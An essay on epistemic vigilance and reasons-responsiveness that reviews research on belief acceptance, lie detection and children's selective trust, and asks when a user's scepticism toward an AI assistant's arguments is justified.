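# Epistemic vigilance and scepticism toward the arguments of AI systems

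## What epistemic vigilance is, and what it means to respond to reasons

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental mechanisms that guard a listener against misinformation from other people. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) proposed in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have a suite of such mechanisms because relying on what others say risks error and deceit. Reasons-responsiveness, a term from the philosophy of free will and moral responsibility, is the capacity to recognise reasons and to change one's beliefs or choices accordingly. Both ideas apply when a listener hears an argument and does not accept it.

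Suppose a user tells an AI assistant that she will drive over a mountain pass on Friday evening. The assistant recommends Saturday morning and gives three reasons: the forecast has snow on the pass after dark, the upper road has no lighting, and her hotel will move the booking for free. She replies, "I don't trust you on this", and keeps her Friday plan.

On one reading, she is guarding well against error. Perhaps the assistant told her last month that a closed road was open, so she now gives very little weight to what it says about roads. On the other reading, she has failed to respond to good reasons. All three claims are true and she could confirm each of them in a minute, but her remark about trust lets her avoid checking them. The remark fits both readings, and the normative question about scepticism toward AI arguments is which reading is right in a given case. Answering it requires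 an account of what vigilance is for and what it means to respond to a reason.

### Why listeners need vigilance

The main danger in listening to other people comes from their interests rather than their incompetence. Sperber and colleagues point out that others make mistakes about as often as the listener does and know things that she does not, so she should benefit from relying on their competence, even blindly. But speaker and listener both put effort into an exchange, and they expect different benefits from it. The listener wants true and relevant information, while the speaker wants to produce an effect in her, such as a belief or a purchase, and does best by saying whatever is most likely to produce it, true or false. When a truth and a falsehood would work equally well, the truth is generally easier to manage. Some speakers gain nothing by misleading, such as parents teaching their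 own children or partners in a joint task. But people also talk to many others whose interests overlap with theirs and rarely coincide exactly.

Sperber and colleagues conclude from this that people's ability to calibrate their trust probably evolved together with their ability to communicate. Misinformation can reduce or cancel the benefits of communication, or make it harmful on balance. If communication were regularly harmful, people would have little reason to keep listening. Yet they communicate constantly, which suggests that they calibrate their trust well enough for both sides to benefit on average.

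This argument infers the existence of a mechanism from the survival of a practice, and its conclusion concerns an average. It doesn't establish how well the mechanism copes with any particular kind of speaker, and Sperber and colleagues call several of their assumptions "rather speculative". They were also writing before chatbots. The nearest case they discuss is Google, whose rankings people rely on while knowing little about how the company produces them. They thought this reliance was not entirely blind, since people adopted the search engine after seeing it succeed. They also thought it was tentative, since users look at the top results first and then presumably exercise fairly ordinary vigilance toward what they find.

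Vigilance differs from distrust. Sperber and colleagues call it the opposite of blind trust, and they illustrate the difference with a walk down a crowded street. People walk among strangers without hesitation, even though they constantly risk colliding. They track the paths of others and watch for the occasional absent-minded or aggressive walker. This monitoring is usually too slight to be conscious or to spoil the walk, but it increases when the surroundings require it. People can trust one another in the street largely because they are all vigilant.

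The analogy is a reply to an older view that people believe what they hear unless something puts them on guard. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid held that God gave humans a disposition to tell the truth and a matching disposition to believe what others tell them. Tyler Burge argued in 1993 that a listener may accept any intelligible statement unless she has stronger reasons not to, and some psychologists have reported experiments supporting the idea that people believe by default. Sperber and colleagues object that a listener who examines claims only when circumstances call for it already needs vigilance to notice those circumstances. They suggest that two processes may run side by side whenever someone speaks. One works out what would make the utterance relevant, on the assumption that the speaker is trustworthy, and the other assesses whether the speaker is trustworthy.

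A vigilant listener's trust can vary with the topic and the occasion. In the article's example, she might trust an acquaintance about Japanese prints, but less so when the acquaintance is selling one. A user might similarly trust an assistant about recipes and doubt it about roads. The words "on this" in the driver's reply are weak evidence that she is being vigilant, since they limit her doubt to one topic. Refusing to believe the assistant about anything would look more like distrust.

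### Understanding without accepting

Speakers want listeners to understand them and to think or act accordingly. In Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's theory of communication, a speaker has an *informative intention* (to inform the audience of something) and a *communicative intention* (to inform the audience of that first intention). A listener who grasps what the speaker wants her to believe has fulfilled the communicative intention, even if she does not believe it.

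Understanding does take provisional trust. In one of the article's examples, Barbara has asked Joan to bring champagne to a dinner party. Andy, who takes Joan for an underpaid junior academic, objects that champagne is expensive, and Barbara answers, "Joan has money." Andy takes her to mean that Joan can easily afford champagne, because that claim would be relevant to him if he accepted it. The interpretation he could most easily agree with is that Joan has some money, as most people do, but that would hardly be worth saying. He has interpreted Barbara *as if* he were going to believe her, and he can still decline to. Sperber and colleagues hold that this tentative trust becomes acceptance only if vigilance gives the listener no reason to doubt.

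The driver may therefore have understood the assistant perfectly, in which case restating the same three reasons more clearly would probably not persuade her. The obstacle would instead be one of the checks that come with understanding. A listener can check whether the source is reliable, which requires both competence (having true information) and benevolence (intending to share it). She can also check the content. A logical proof and the spoken sentence "I am mute" are respectively believable and unbelievable whoever says them, but she has to compare most claims with what she already believes. When the speaker offers an argument, she can also check whether the premises support the conclusion.

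### Receptivity and reactivity

The philosopher Artūrs Logins uses "reason" to mean a consideration that favours an action, a belief or an emotion. For example, snow on the pass is a reason to leave on Saturday. The most influential account of what it takes to respond to reasons comes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who wanted to know what kind of control over an action makes a person a fitting target of praise or blame for it. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their book *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they divide the capacity into *receptivity*, the ability to recognise reasons, and *reactivity*, the ability to choose and act on the reasons recognised. Because both are abilities, what a person did on one occasion does not settle whether she has them. Fischer and Ravizza therefore consider what she would do in other circumstances if the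 same mechanism, meaning the process that led to her action, were at work.

They had to decide how much of each ability to require. Requiring the person to recognise and act on every sufficient reason to do otherwise would be too strict. A weak-willed shoplifter who knows that stealing is wrong but steals anyway would fail that test, yet he is surely responsible. Requiring only one possible scenario in which he responds to a reason would be too lenient. The paper *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, which applies the theory to autism, describes a shoplifter who could resist his desire to steal only if a teenager were reading the novel *Ham on Rye* in the café next door. He would see this as a reason to stop, and would stop. Hardly anyone would say he controls his stealing.

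Fischer and Ravizza settle on a middle position, moderate reasons-responsiveness, which sets a higher standard for receptivity than for reactivity. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, spell out the two conditions, which in slightly simplified form are these:

- *Regular receptivity*: in a range of possible scenarios the same kind of mechanism operates, the person has sufficient reason to do otherwise, and she recognises it. Together these scenarios must make an understandable pattern.
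- *Weak reactivity*: in at least one such scenario she also does otherwise, and does so for that reason.

Fischer and Ravizza require a person's recognition of reasons to follow a comprehensible pattern. For example, someone who buys a concert ticket for $50 might recognise a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it, but not a price of $6 million. Unless she has an explanation that makes sense of this, it is hard to believe she grasps price as a reason at all, even though she gets the $5 million case right. Fischer and Ravizza propose testing for a pattern with an imaginary interview, in which a third party asks her about actual and hypothetical cases and checks whether her answers form a pattern that is comprehensible given her own preferences, values and beliefs. Her values may be odd, but the pattern must be at least minimally grounded in reality.

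Fischer and Ravizza think one case is enough to show reactivity, because reactivity is "all of a piece": a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason can react to any. This is the most disputed part of their theory. Alfred Mele imagined Fred, an agoraphobic who has not left his house in ten years and misses his daughter's wedding. Fred fears fire even more than he fears the street, so if the house had been burning that day, he would have gone out, and to the wedding. He therefore meets the condition of weak reactivity. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) say that he is responsible for staying at home, though they would not be inclined to blame him. His fear is strong but not irresistible, and this separates him from someone whose brain another person is manipulating. The distinction seems real, but it leaves "can respond to reasons" meaning rather little in Fred's case, since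 nothing short of a house fire would get him to leave.

Todd and Tognazzini attack the other half of the theory. Their character Tony slaps a man to amuse a friend. Tony can see anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but he inexplicably cannot see this man's pain as a reason. If this pattern of recognition counts as understandable, the theory makes Tony responsible for a slap he could see no reason against. If it does not, he would also escape responsibility for slapping anyone else, even though he can see why he should not. Todd and Tognazzini conclude that an adequate theory must at least require the person to be able to recognise the sufficient reason that is actually present. This seems right, and it applies to listeners too. A user who is generally sensible may still be unable to recognise the particular reasons in front of her.

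*Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason* (Fischer and Ravizza 1992) summarises Susan Wolf's view that a responsible person must be able to do the right thing for the right reasons, guided by what is true and good. Philosophers often call this ability *normative competence*. It requires more than an intelligible pattern, because a person's judgements can be coherent enough for an interviewer to follow and still be mistaken.

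### From action to belief

Fischer, Ravizza and Wolf were concerned with actions and who deserves praise or blame for them. The driver's reply involves a choice, but also beliefs about snow and hotels, so the definitions need some adjustment to cover beliefs.

The gap between recognising a reason and reacting to it is narrower for belief than for action. People often see that they should leave a party and then stay, but it is much stranger to judge that the evidence for snow is sufficient and still not believe that it will snow. Failures to respond to an argument about facts will therefore mostly be failures of receptivity, in which the listener does not see a consideration as evidence or gives it far too little weight. Reactivity matters again when the listener moves from belief to plan, since the driver might believe everything the assistant told her and still set off on Friday.

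Incentives also don't count as reasons for belief. A price of $5 million is a reason not to buy a ticket, and a fire is a reason to leave the house, but these are reasons for action. An offer of $5 million for believing that the pass will be clear gives the driver a motive to believe it but no evidence that it is true. To find out whether her belief responds to reasons, an interviewer would have to vary the evidence, for example by asking what she would think if the highway authority had published the same forecast.

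The driver must either leave on Friday or not, but she can believe the assistant's forecast about the snow, disbelieve it or suspend judgement. If she says "I don't trust you on this", she need not think the forecast is false. She may only mean that the assistant's statement doesn't settle the matter, which is a more modest claim and easier to defend.

Finally, whether the belief stays open to evidence matters more here than blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* cite Bernard Berofsky on a related idea in psychology and psychiatry, that some inner states undermine autonomy because they persist unaffected by experience and new information. Either settled distrust of the assistant or settled faith in it could be such a state.

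### A doubt about the speaker as a reason

Vigilance toward a source and responsiveness to reasons are connected, because a speaker's word is itself a kind of reason. Sperber and colleagues, discussing the philosopher Paul Grice, compare two ways of learning about a seashell. If a man takes a seashell out of his pocket, his friend believes in it because she has seen it. If he only says that it is there, her reason for believing in it is that he has told her so, and by asserting it he has committed himself to giving her genuine information. This second reason is only as good as his competence and honesty. Learning that he often makes things up would weaken it, even though that is evidence about him and not about seashells. Philosophers call this *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence about the reliability of a source, or of one's own judgement, rather than about the matter itself.

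So if the assistant did get a road closure wrong last month, the driver is responding to a reason when she doubts its forecast. She would be less responsive to reasons if she ignored the error and took the forecast on trust.

How much of the argument the driver has reason to doubt depends on what she has to take on the assistant's word. Grice noticed that arguments are a special case, since someone who argues "p, q, therefore r" usually wants the listener to accept r because it follows from p and q, rather than on the speaker's authority. The driver has only the assistant's word for the snow forecast and the hotel's terms until she looks them up, but she can judge for herself that snow on an unlit road makes a drive more dangerous. Once she has read the forecast on the weather service's own page, the assistant's mistake last month about a closed road is no longer a reason to doubt the snow.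 It could still be a reason to wonder what the assistant left out, because a speaker can mislead by selecting which true premises to present.

Tony is wrong to make an exception for one man, because pain is a reason against a slap no matter whose pain it is. But a report of snow is stronger or weaker evidence depending on who makes it. A user can reasonably accept a claim from the highway authority and hesitate over the same claim from a chatbot, provided that her doubt is based on something about the chatbot, such as its record on roads or an interest its maker has in her plans. She must also be willing to revise that doubt in response to evidence. If she would still doubt the chatbot after a year of accurate road reports, and with the hotel's own terms open on her screen, she is treating its reasons much as Tony treats one man's pain.

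## Learning invented words: do people believe whatever they understand?

Epistemic vigilance requires that a listener can understand a claim without believing it. Descartes thought people can do this, because the mind examines a new idea before accepting or rejecting it. Spinoza thought that people accept an idea in the act of understanding it, and that they reject false ideas only afterwards, with extra effort. If Spinoza was right, the driver in the previous section believed the assistant's claim about the snow as soon as she understood it, and "I don't trust you on this" was her attempt to undo that belief.

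Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, found a way to test the two views against each other. They compare the mind to a library that holds mostly nonfiction. A librarian who follows Descartes puts a red tag on every novel and a blue tag on every other book, so an unread book has no tag. A librarian who follows Spinoza tags only the novels, which saves work but makes an unread novel look like nonfiction. Once the tagging is finished, readers can tell novels from nonfiction equally well in both libraries. If the tagging is interrupted, readers in the Spinozan library will mistake untagged novels for nonfiction, but they will never mistake nonfiction for novels.

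### The Hopi experiment

Thirty-five students at the University of Texas thought they were learning words of Hopi, a Native American language. A computer showed them 28 sentences such as "A monishna is a star", for eight seconds each. The experimenters had made up the nouns, so nobody could judge the sentences from prior knowledge. After most sentences there was a pause, and then the word "true" or "false" appeared. Sometimes a tone sounded just after that word, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. Later they saw the sentences again as questions ("Is a monishna a star?") and chose between "true", "false", "no information" and "never seen".

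| Answer at the test | No tone | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| True sentence, answered "true" | 55% | 58% |
| False sentence, answered "false" | 55% | 35% |
| True sentence, answered "false" | 22% | 17% |
| False sentence, answered "true" | 21% | 33% |

The tone did not impair memory for true sentences, but it cut correct answers about false ones by 20 percentage points. Spinoza's view predicts this asymmetry. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that students accepted every sentence as they read it, and that the tone kept them from later marking some as false.

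The students might instead have forgotten the interrupted sentences and guessed "true". But when the test included sentences they had never seen, they called 8% of them false and only 3% true. They also took no longer to answer about interrupted sentences, although being unsure might have slowed them down. The statistical evidence is fairly weak, though. Each student saw only two false sentences with a tone, and the share of false sentences taken for true rose from 21% to 33%, which fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p = .067).

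A second experiment tested whether a warning helps. Twenty women watched videos of smiling men and learned, before or after each face, whether the man's happiness was real. A distracting task cut correct answers about fake smiles from 65% to 35% and left answers about real ones roughly unchanged (60% and 65%). Knowing in advance that a smile was fake did not prevent this drop. If this holds generally, a user who reads "this chatbot makes mistakes" before a conversation would still begin by believing each claim.

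In a later study by Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, participants read crime reports in which the colour of the ink marked some statements as false. Readers who were distracted or short of time recommended prison terms that were shifted towards what the false statements suggested. The effect therefore went beyond misremembering which statements were marked false, since it changed the readers' judgments. The philosophical paper *Belief* uses evidence of this kind to defend Spinoza's view, on the grounds that people reason from information they take in while distracted, just as they reason from their beliefs.

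### Statements whose falsehood matters

Sperber and colleagues object that these sentences gave participants no reason to be vigilant. People put very little effort into checking claims that are irrelevant to them. Someone who overhears a radio comment about a sport she doesn't follow is unlikely to decide whether she believes it. If she had to guess, she might guess that it was true, since the speaker asserted it. The Hopi sentences are also odd because participants could infer nothing from learning that a monishna is not a star, since it could be anything else.

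Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, changed this feature of the experiment. Twenty Princeton students saw photographs of people, each with a statement marked true or false of that person. Some statements were uninformative if false. For example, a reader learns little from being told that someone doesn't walk barefoot to work, because most people don't. Other statements, such as that someone owns a television, were informative if false, because a person without one is unusual and a reader can form an impression of him. As before, a tone sometimes distracted the students.

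Distraction harmed memory for falsehood but not for truth, as Gilbert had found, when the statements were uninformative if false. It had no such effect when they were informative if false. Hasson and colleagues suggest that a reader of the television statement can store what its falsehood implies, for instance that the man is bookish, instead of storing the statement with a "false" tag.

Their second experiment measured belief closer to the moment of reading. Sixteen students read a statement such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best" and then had to decide quickly whether a string of letters was an English word. If understanding a statement means believing it, students should recognise "optimist" as quickly after a statement of unknown truth as after a true one. Instead, they took 626 milliseconds after statements marked true, 698 after statements of unknown truth and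 721 after statements marked false. The sample was small, and a defender of Spinoza could reply that the label "true" strengthened a belief the students already had. But the result counts against the idea that people treat an unverified claim just like a confirmed one.

### Claims that readers can check

In ordinary life people can compare much of what they hear with what they know. In *You don't have to believe everything you read*, Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008) repeated the Hopi procedure with real facts. They used some statements on which students held firm views ("Perfume contains scents", "Soft soap is edible") and others on which they did not ("Krypton is a noble gas", "Toothpaste contains sulfur"). Thirty-six students read 96 statements with their truth values, with a distracting tone during half of the statements, and then answered questions under a time limit, with late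 answers counted as wrong.

When students had only weak beliefs, the tone lowered their accuracy on false statements from 55% to 45%. When they had strong beliefs, accuracy fell from 83% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Tighter time limits hurt students less on familiar facts they had already read in the experiment than on familiar facts they had not. This suggests that they did some of the checking on first reading, rather than relying entirely on knowing at the test that soap is not edible.

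A further experiment gives better evidence that such checking is automatic. Richter and colleagues showed 32 students short sentences one word at a time and asked them only whether a given word was spelled correctly. When the last word was spelled correctly, students took 893 milliseconds to answer "yes" if it completed a false sentence and 744 if it completed a true one. When the word was misspelled and the right answer was "no", the gap was much smaller (729 for false sentences and 682 for true ones). Reading a false sentence seems to have given students an urge to say "no", which slowed them down when the right answer was "yes".

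These experiments show coherence checking on sentences that nearly everyone knows to be false. They provide less evidence about claims on which the listener has no firm view, which are usually the claims she needs to learn from others. The toothpaste sentence produced the same kind of error as the Hopi words. The driver may know that snow makes roads dangerous but know nothing about Friday's weather, which would leave her little to check the forecast against. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* applies Gilbert's model to people who look up health information online, and suggests that haste and stress may leave them at the stage of automatic acceptance. This is most plausible for unfamiliar medical claims, since a hurried reader should still resist advice that contradicts something she knows well.

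Even for unfamiliar claims, though, the errors may come from guessing. Let *d* be the chance that someone remembers whether a sentence was marked true or false, and let *g* be the chance that she guesses "true" when she does not remember. Leaving aside the other possible answers, she is right about a true sentence with probability *d* + (1 − *d*)*g*, and about a false one with probability *d* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *g*). Suppose that *g* is 0.7 and that distraction lowers *d* from 0.4 to 0.2 for both kinds of sentence. Accuracy then falls from 82% to 76% on true sentences and from 58% to 44% on false ones. The drop is smaller for true sentences because people who forget usually guess "true". Gilbert's test with unseen sentences does not fully rule this out, because people may guess differently about a sentence they recognise.

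Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, separated memory from guessing with a more detailed model of this kind. They told 208 participants that a consumer institute had tested claims about fictitious products, such as a jam without additives, and showed most of the claims with a verdict. Most verdicts were "true" for one group and "false" for the other. Spinoza's view that people tag only falsehoods predicts better memory for "false" verdicts, but neither group showed a significant difference. The estimated chance of remembering a verdict was 62% for "true" and 66% for "false" in the mostly true group, and 61% and 57% in the mostly false group. Guesses depended heavily on which verdict was more common. Participants who had forgotten a verdict, but thought there had been one, guessed "true" around 70% of the time in the mostly true group and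 less than 30% in the mostly false group. The study involved no distraction, so it doesn't repeat Gilbert's test, but it shows that leaning toward "true" can be a sensible guess about the source.

Plausibility seems to matter too. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with claims about the real world. People mistook false claims for true ones more often than the reverse when the claims were plausible, but less often when they were implausible. This would be hard to explain if people accepted every claim before considering how likely it was.

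### Trusting until something looks wrong

A more moderate view is that people can withhold belief but rarely do. According to the communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory (2014), people presume that what others tell them is basically honest, which makes communication efficient. Levine accepts that this leaves them open to occasional deceit, but he thinks the risk is worth taking because most communication is honest. His book *Duped* adds that a few prolific liars tell most of the lies.

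Believing everything can lead to fewer mistakes than trying to spot lies, even for someone who is good at spotting them. Suppose that 95 of every 100 statements someone hears are honest. If she believes all of them, she makes five mistakes. If she judges each one with 80% accuracy, she rejects 19 honest statements and accepts one lie, which makes 20 mistakes. People are much less accurate than this at spotting lies. Even at 80% accuracy, checking is better only if believing a lie does nearly five times as much harm as rejecting a truth. So believing by default may be reasonable in small talk but a poor policy when someone asks for a bank transfer.

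Sperber and colleagues objected to Reid and Burge that noticing when to be careful already takes vigilance, and the same objection applies to Levine's theory. Levine answers that suspicion is triggered when listeners learn that the speaker has a motive to lie, notice something odd in his manner, hear a warning from someone else, or already know that what he says is false. But listeners must first recognise the motive as a motive, or compare the false statement with what they know. The spelling experiment suggests that people make such comparisons without trying. Sperber and colleagues attribute the difficulty to picturing the mind as a flow chart, in which each mechanism is inactive until the process reaches it.

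Levine could reply that noticing a motive is just part of understanding the situation and needs no separate mechanism. The two sides would then disagree mostly about what to call listeners' behaviour. Both accept that people believe most of what they hear and sometimes stop believing. They still differ on whether some low-level monitoring continues while people believe. Levine and Street, in *Lie–truth judgments*, find a similar overlap between truth-default theory and a rival account in which people judge honesty from whatever information they have. The proposed mechanisms are very different, but many of the predictions about behaviour are the same.

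### Mercier's case against gullibility

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist and one of Sperber's co-authors on *Epistemic Vigilance*, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most writers assume. He says attempts at mass persuasion mostly fail unless they tell an audience what it is already inclined to believe. Nazi radio propaganda seems to have worked mainly where antisemitism had a long history. In field experiments during American general elections, canvassing and advertising had an average effect close to zero on people's choice of candidate. Mercier thinks people err more often by rejecting what they should accept, as when they refuse a safe vaccine. Recognising a good source or argument takes some work, and people who can't do it fall back on what they already believe.

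Distraction should make people stubborn on this account and credulous on Gilbert's. The evidence is mixed. Richter and colleagues cite experiments in which people's attitudes resisted persuasion even under distraction, while Gilbert and colleagues cite older work in which distraction made people easier to persuade. Both could be right, since a distracted listener may miss the flaw in a bad argument or the force of a good one.

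The failure of propaganda is also weaker evidence for vigilance than it looks, because people who ignored every message, good or bad, would resist propaganda too. Mercier's argument requires that people accept good messages more readily than bad ones, and near-zero campaign effects can't show that. Unlike a broadcast, a chatbot can also answer a listener's particular objection.

The best evidence against Mercier is that repetition makes statements seem truer. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino reported in 1977 that students gave higher truth ratings to trivia statements they had seen in earlier sessions. In 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues found the effect even for falsehoods that participants knew enough to reject, so background knowledge protects people less than Richter's results might suggest. Gilbert and colleagues had found something similar in 1990, when they taught students facts about an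 imaginary animal, the glark, and later had them judge sentences about it. The students correctly rejected false sentences 83.1% of the time, but only 75.5% of the time if they had speed-read the sentence about ten seconds earlier. Students who had judged the sentence the first time did better the second time, so the harm came from reading without evaluating.

Mercier can reply that familiarity is often a reasonable guide, because a claim may be familiar from several people who each had grounds for it, and that a small shift in ratings of trivia is much less than a change of mind about something important. The first point does not apply when all the repetitions come from one speaker. If a chatbot makes the same unsupported claim in five conversations, its user has no more evidence after the fifth than after the first, so any confidence she has gained by then is unjustified.

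## Children choosing whom to believe: how people monitor a source

A listener can discount one speaker's repetitions only if she keeps track of who said what and how reliable each speaker has been. This tracking is part of source vigilance, which psychologists have studied closely in young children. In the earliest signs of vigilance that Sperber and colleagues describe, children react to what someone says. At 16 months, infants notice when someone uses a familiar word for the wrong thing, and by the age of two children often contradict statements they believe to be false. Children start choosing between speakers a little later.

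### Tracking who has been right

Clément, Koenig and Harris (2004), in *The ontogenesis of trust*, introduced two puppets to children aged three to five. The experimenters said that one puppet always gave the right answer and the other gave strange answers, and the children then watched both puppets behave as described. The experiments tested whether children expected the puppets to keep behaving this way, which puppet they believed about something new, and what they did when the reliable puppet contradicted something they had seen for themselves.

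Most four-year-olds expected the accurate puppet to stay accurate and believed it over the other, but they ignored it when it contradicted what they had seen themselves. They therefore treated the puppet's record as evidence, and gave it less weight than their own observation. Three-year-olds were less selective about whom they trusted.

In *Trust in Testimony*, Koenig and Harris (2004) had three- and four-year-olds listen to two people name familiar objects, one correctly and one incorrectly (calling a ball a shoe, for example). The two people then gave names for objects the children had never seen. Children who could say which person had been right or wrong trusted selectively when learning the new names.

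This kind of record-keeping need not involve much insight into other minds. Sperber and colleagues mention that vervet and rhesus monkeys stop acting on alarm calls from an animal that has repeatedly given false alarms. The monkeys may simply be treating that animal's calls as noise rather than rejecting a message.

*Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues, 2007) tested whether children track how often a speaker is right. Across two experiments, the more accurate speaker was right 100% or 75% of the time, and the less accurate one 25% or 0%. Four-year-olds preferred the more accurate speaker in every pairing, but three-year-olds did so only when one of the speakers had made no mistakes. This suggests that three-year-olds stop trusting anyone who makes a single error, while four-year-olds compare how often people err. A user who dismisses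 an AI assistant for getting one road closure wrong, without considering how many it got right, is judging it the way three-year-olds seem to judge speakers.

Children also tend to believe people they know, but from about age four a poor record can weaken this preference. In *Choosing your informant*, Corriveau and Harris (2009) had a familiar teacher and an unfamiliar one give conflicting information to children aged three, four and five. At first, all three age groups preferred the familiar teacher. The children then watched one of the two teachers name common objects wrongly. This made little difference to the three-year-olds. The older children trusted the familiar teacher even more if she had been accurate and less if she had been wrong, and the loss of trust was clearest among the five-year-olds.

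### Kind puppets, liars and deceivers

A speaker's record of accuracy shows whether they tend to be right, but not whether they are benevolent. In *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, Mascaro and Sperber (2009) report three studies on this with children aged three to five.

| What the experimenters told the children | What success required | When children managed it |
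|---|---|---|
| One puppet is kind and another is mean | Preferring what the kind puppet says | By age 3 |
| The puppet is a "big liar" who always tells lies | Working out that its statement is false | From age 4 |
| The puppet is mean and doesn't want you to find the sweet | Expecting it to mislead you about where the sweet is | From about 4, improving until about 6 |

The three tasks require different abilities. A child can believe the kind puppet over the mean one just because she likes kind puppets, without understanding that mean ones say false things. The liar task requires her to connect the speaker with falsehood, and three-year-olds tended to believe the puppet even after hearing that it always lied. Older children inferred that the opposite of what it said was true, but the experimenters had already told them that the statement would be false. In the sweet task, the children had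 to work this out themselves from what the puppet wanted.

To work this out, the child must represent something like "she believes that not-P but wants me to believe that P", as Sperber and colleagues put it. She has to keep apart where the sweet is, where the puppet thinks it is, and where the puppet wants her to think it is. Around the same age, children begin to pass the standard false-belief test, in which a character leaves something in one place, someone moves it while he is away, and the child has to say where he will look for it. Sperber and colleagues doubt that children become vigilant because they come to understand that beliefs can be false, since newer non-verbal tests suggest that infants expect people to act on false beliefs by their second year. They propose that a general improvement in self-control may help with both tasks, or that children get better at the false-belief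 test because they have started to worry about being misled.

In *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals*, Mascaro and Sperber (2019) report two later experiments with 81 three- and four-year-olds. A malevolent informant always used a marker or an arrow to indicate the empty one of two boxes. Children of both ages learned to avoid the box it indicated, but they could have done this by noticing that the reward was never where the marker was, without thinking about what the informant wanted. Children seem to have more difficulty with ordinary speech. In *Optimistic expectations about communication explain children's difficulties in hiding, lying, and mistrusting liars*, Mascaro, Morin and Sperber (2017) suggest that preschoolers often fail to notice deception because of a trusting stance that supports verbal communication. This fits the earlier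 point that understanding an utterance takes provisional trust, which young children may find hard to withdraw afterwards.

Source vigilance therefore draws on at least three things: a record of past accuracy, a judgement of goodwill, and the ability to see that someone may want you to believe what he does not believe himself. Children do not acquire them all at once, and adults can use one without the others. (What goodwill could mean in a chatbot is less obvious than what accuracy means.)

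### What a general impression leaves out

Ideally a listener would adjust her trust to the topic, the audience and the circumstances, but this takes a lot of work. Someone with 20 acquaintances who talk to her about ten topics would need 200 records of competence, most of them based on one or two remarks, and she would also have to consider what each person stood to gain on each occasion. Forming a general impression of each acquaintance requires only 20 judgements, each informed by everything that person tells her. Sperber and colleagues think people sometimes make the finer adjustments but commonly rely on the general impression.

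People quickly form impressions of how trustworthy someone is from their face. Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov showed participants photographs of faces, either for a tenth of a second or for as long as they liked, and asked how trustworthy each person was. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.73, slightly higher than the 0.69 for attractiveness, which really is a property of appearance. This shows that the judgement is quick and stable, but not that it is accurate. People also tend to trust those with baby-like faces, though there is no apparent reason to think that such people are more honest.

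People also overestimate how much someone's behaviour reflects his character rather than his situation. If a colleague is scrupulous about expenses, they may form a general impression that he is honest and believe his explanation of why his project is late, even though he has something to hide about the delay. Sperber and colleagues reply that such impressions may still have some basis, because some people might make a policy of being trustworthy to protect their long-term reputation, and their manner might reveal it. That would justify trusting one stranger slightly more than another, but not much confidence in a particular statement.

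### Telling when someone is lying

Sperber and colleagues argued that vigilance helps to keep communication worthwhile for listeners. In *The evolution of testimony*, the philosopher Kourken Michaelian (2013) objects that for this to be true, listeners must not only look out for deception but often detect it, and the evidence suggests they don't.

Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of 206 documents on lie detection in 2006. People who judged statements as they heard them, without training or equipment, were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They correctly classified 61% of true statements and 47% of lies. If one statement in 20 is a lie, this ability helps little. An average listener would suspect 47% of the lies but also 39% of the true statements, so her suspicion would raise the chance that a statement is a lie from 5% to only about 6%.

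Lies are hard to detect largely because liars give few signs. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64% of people said that liars look away. Michaelian cites a review by the psychologist Aldert Vrij of 46 studies that tested this belief. Liars looked away more often in five of them, truth-tellers did so in six, and the remaining 35 found no relationship. Experience and training seem to make people only slightly better at detecting lies, and accuracy varies little from person to person.

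Levine's explanation for this pattern, which Michaelian adopts, is that a few liars may be obvious to almost anybody while the rest are undetectable. Exam scores can be explained in a similar way. Nearly every student might score about 55 out of 100 on a true-or-false exam because each knows a tenth of the material and guesses the rest. But the scores would look the same if ten questions were so easy that everyone got them right and the other 90 so hard that everyone guessed. If liars differ as these questions do, people could be right 54% of the time without monitoring speakers constantly.

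Sperber and colleagues knew this research and conceded that lies are hard to detect from behaviour, and that adults struggle to spot even those of three-year-olds. They thought psychologists should instead study how trust varies with the topic and situation. Michaelian answers that this assumes people calibrate their trust well, which is the point in dispute. He thinks the experiments with children don't settle it either, because the experimenters either described the puppets to the children or let them observe the puppets' track record. The children showed that they could use evidence of unreliability once they had it, but not that they could tell whether an unknown speaker was lying.

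This limits what the child studies can prove, but they are still relevant. Adults often know the past record of family, colleagues or a newspaper they read every day. Michaelian says people have direct evidence of trustworthiness in only a minority of their interactions, but he gives no figures, and the share is probably larger for the speakers they rely on most.

### Why most speakers are honest

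If listeners rarely catch lies, something else must keep communication reliable. Michaelian argues that speakers are mostly honest because lying has drawbacks for them. Liars risk their reputation, and normally socialised people feel bad about breaking a rule against lying. Lying also takes more mental effort than telling the truth, because liars have to invent a coherent story, suppress the truth that comes to mind first, watch their own behaviour and watch the listener for signs of doubt. If these drawbacks keep speakers mostly honest, Levine's policy of believing by default is sensible even for listeners who are bad at spotting lies.

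Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, replied that speakers' honesty results largely from hearers' vigilance. The original article had already suggested that an audience's vigilance limits the situations in which dishonesty benefits the speaker. On this view, a low rate of lying is not evidence that vigilance is unimportant, just as a low rate of shoplifting in a guarded shop is not evidence that the guards are useless.

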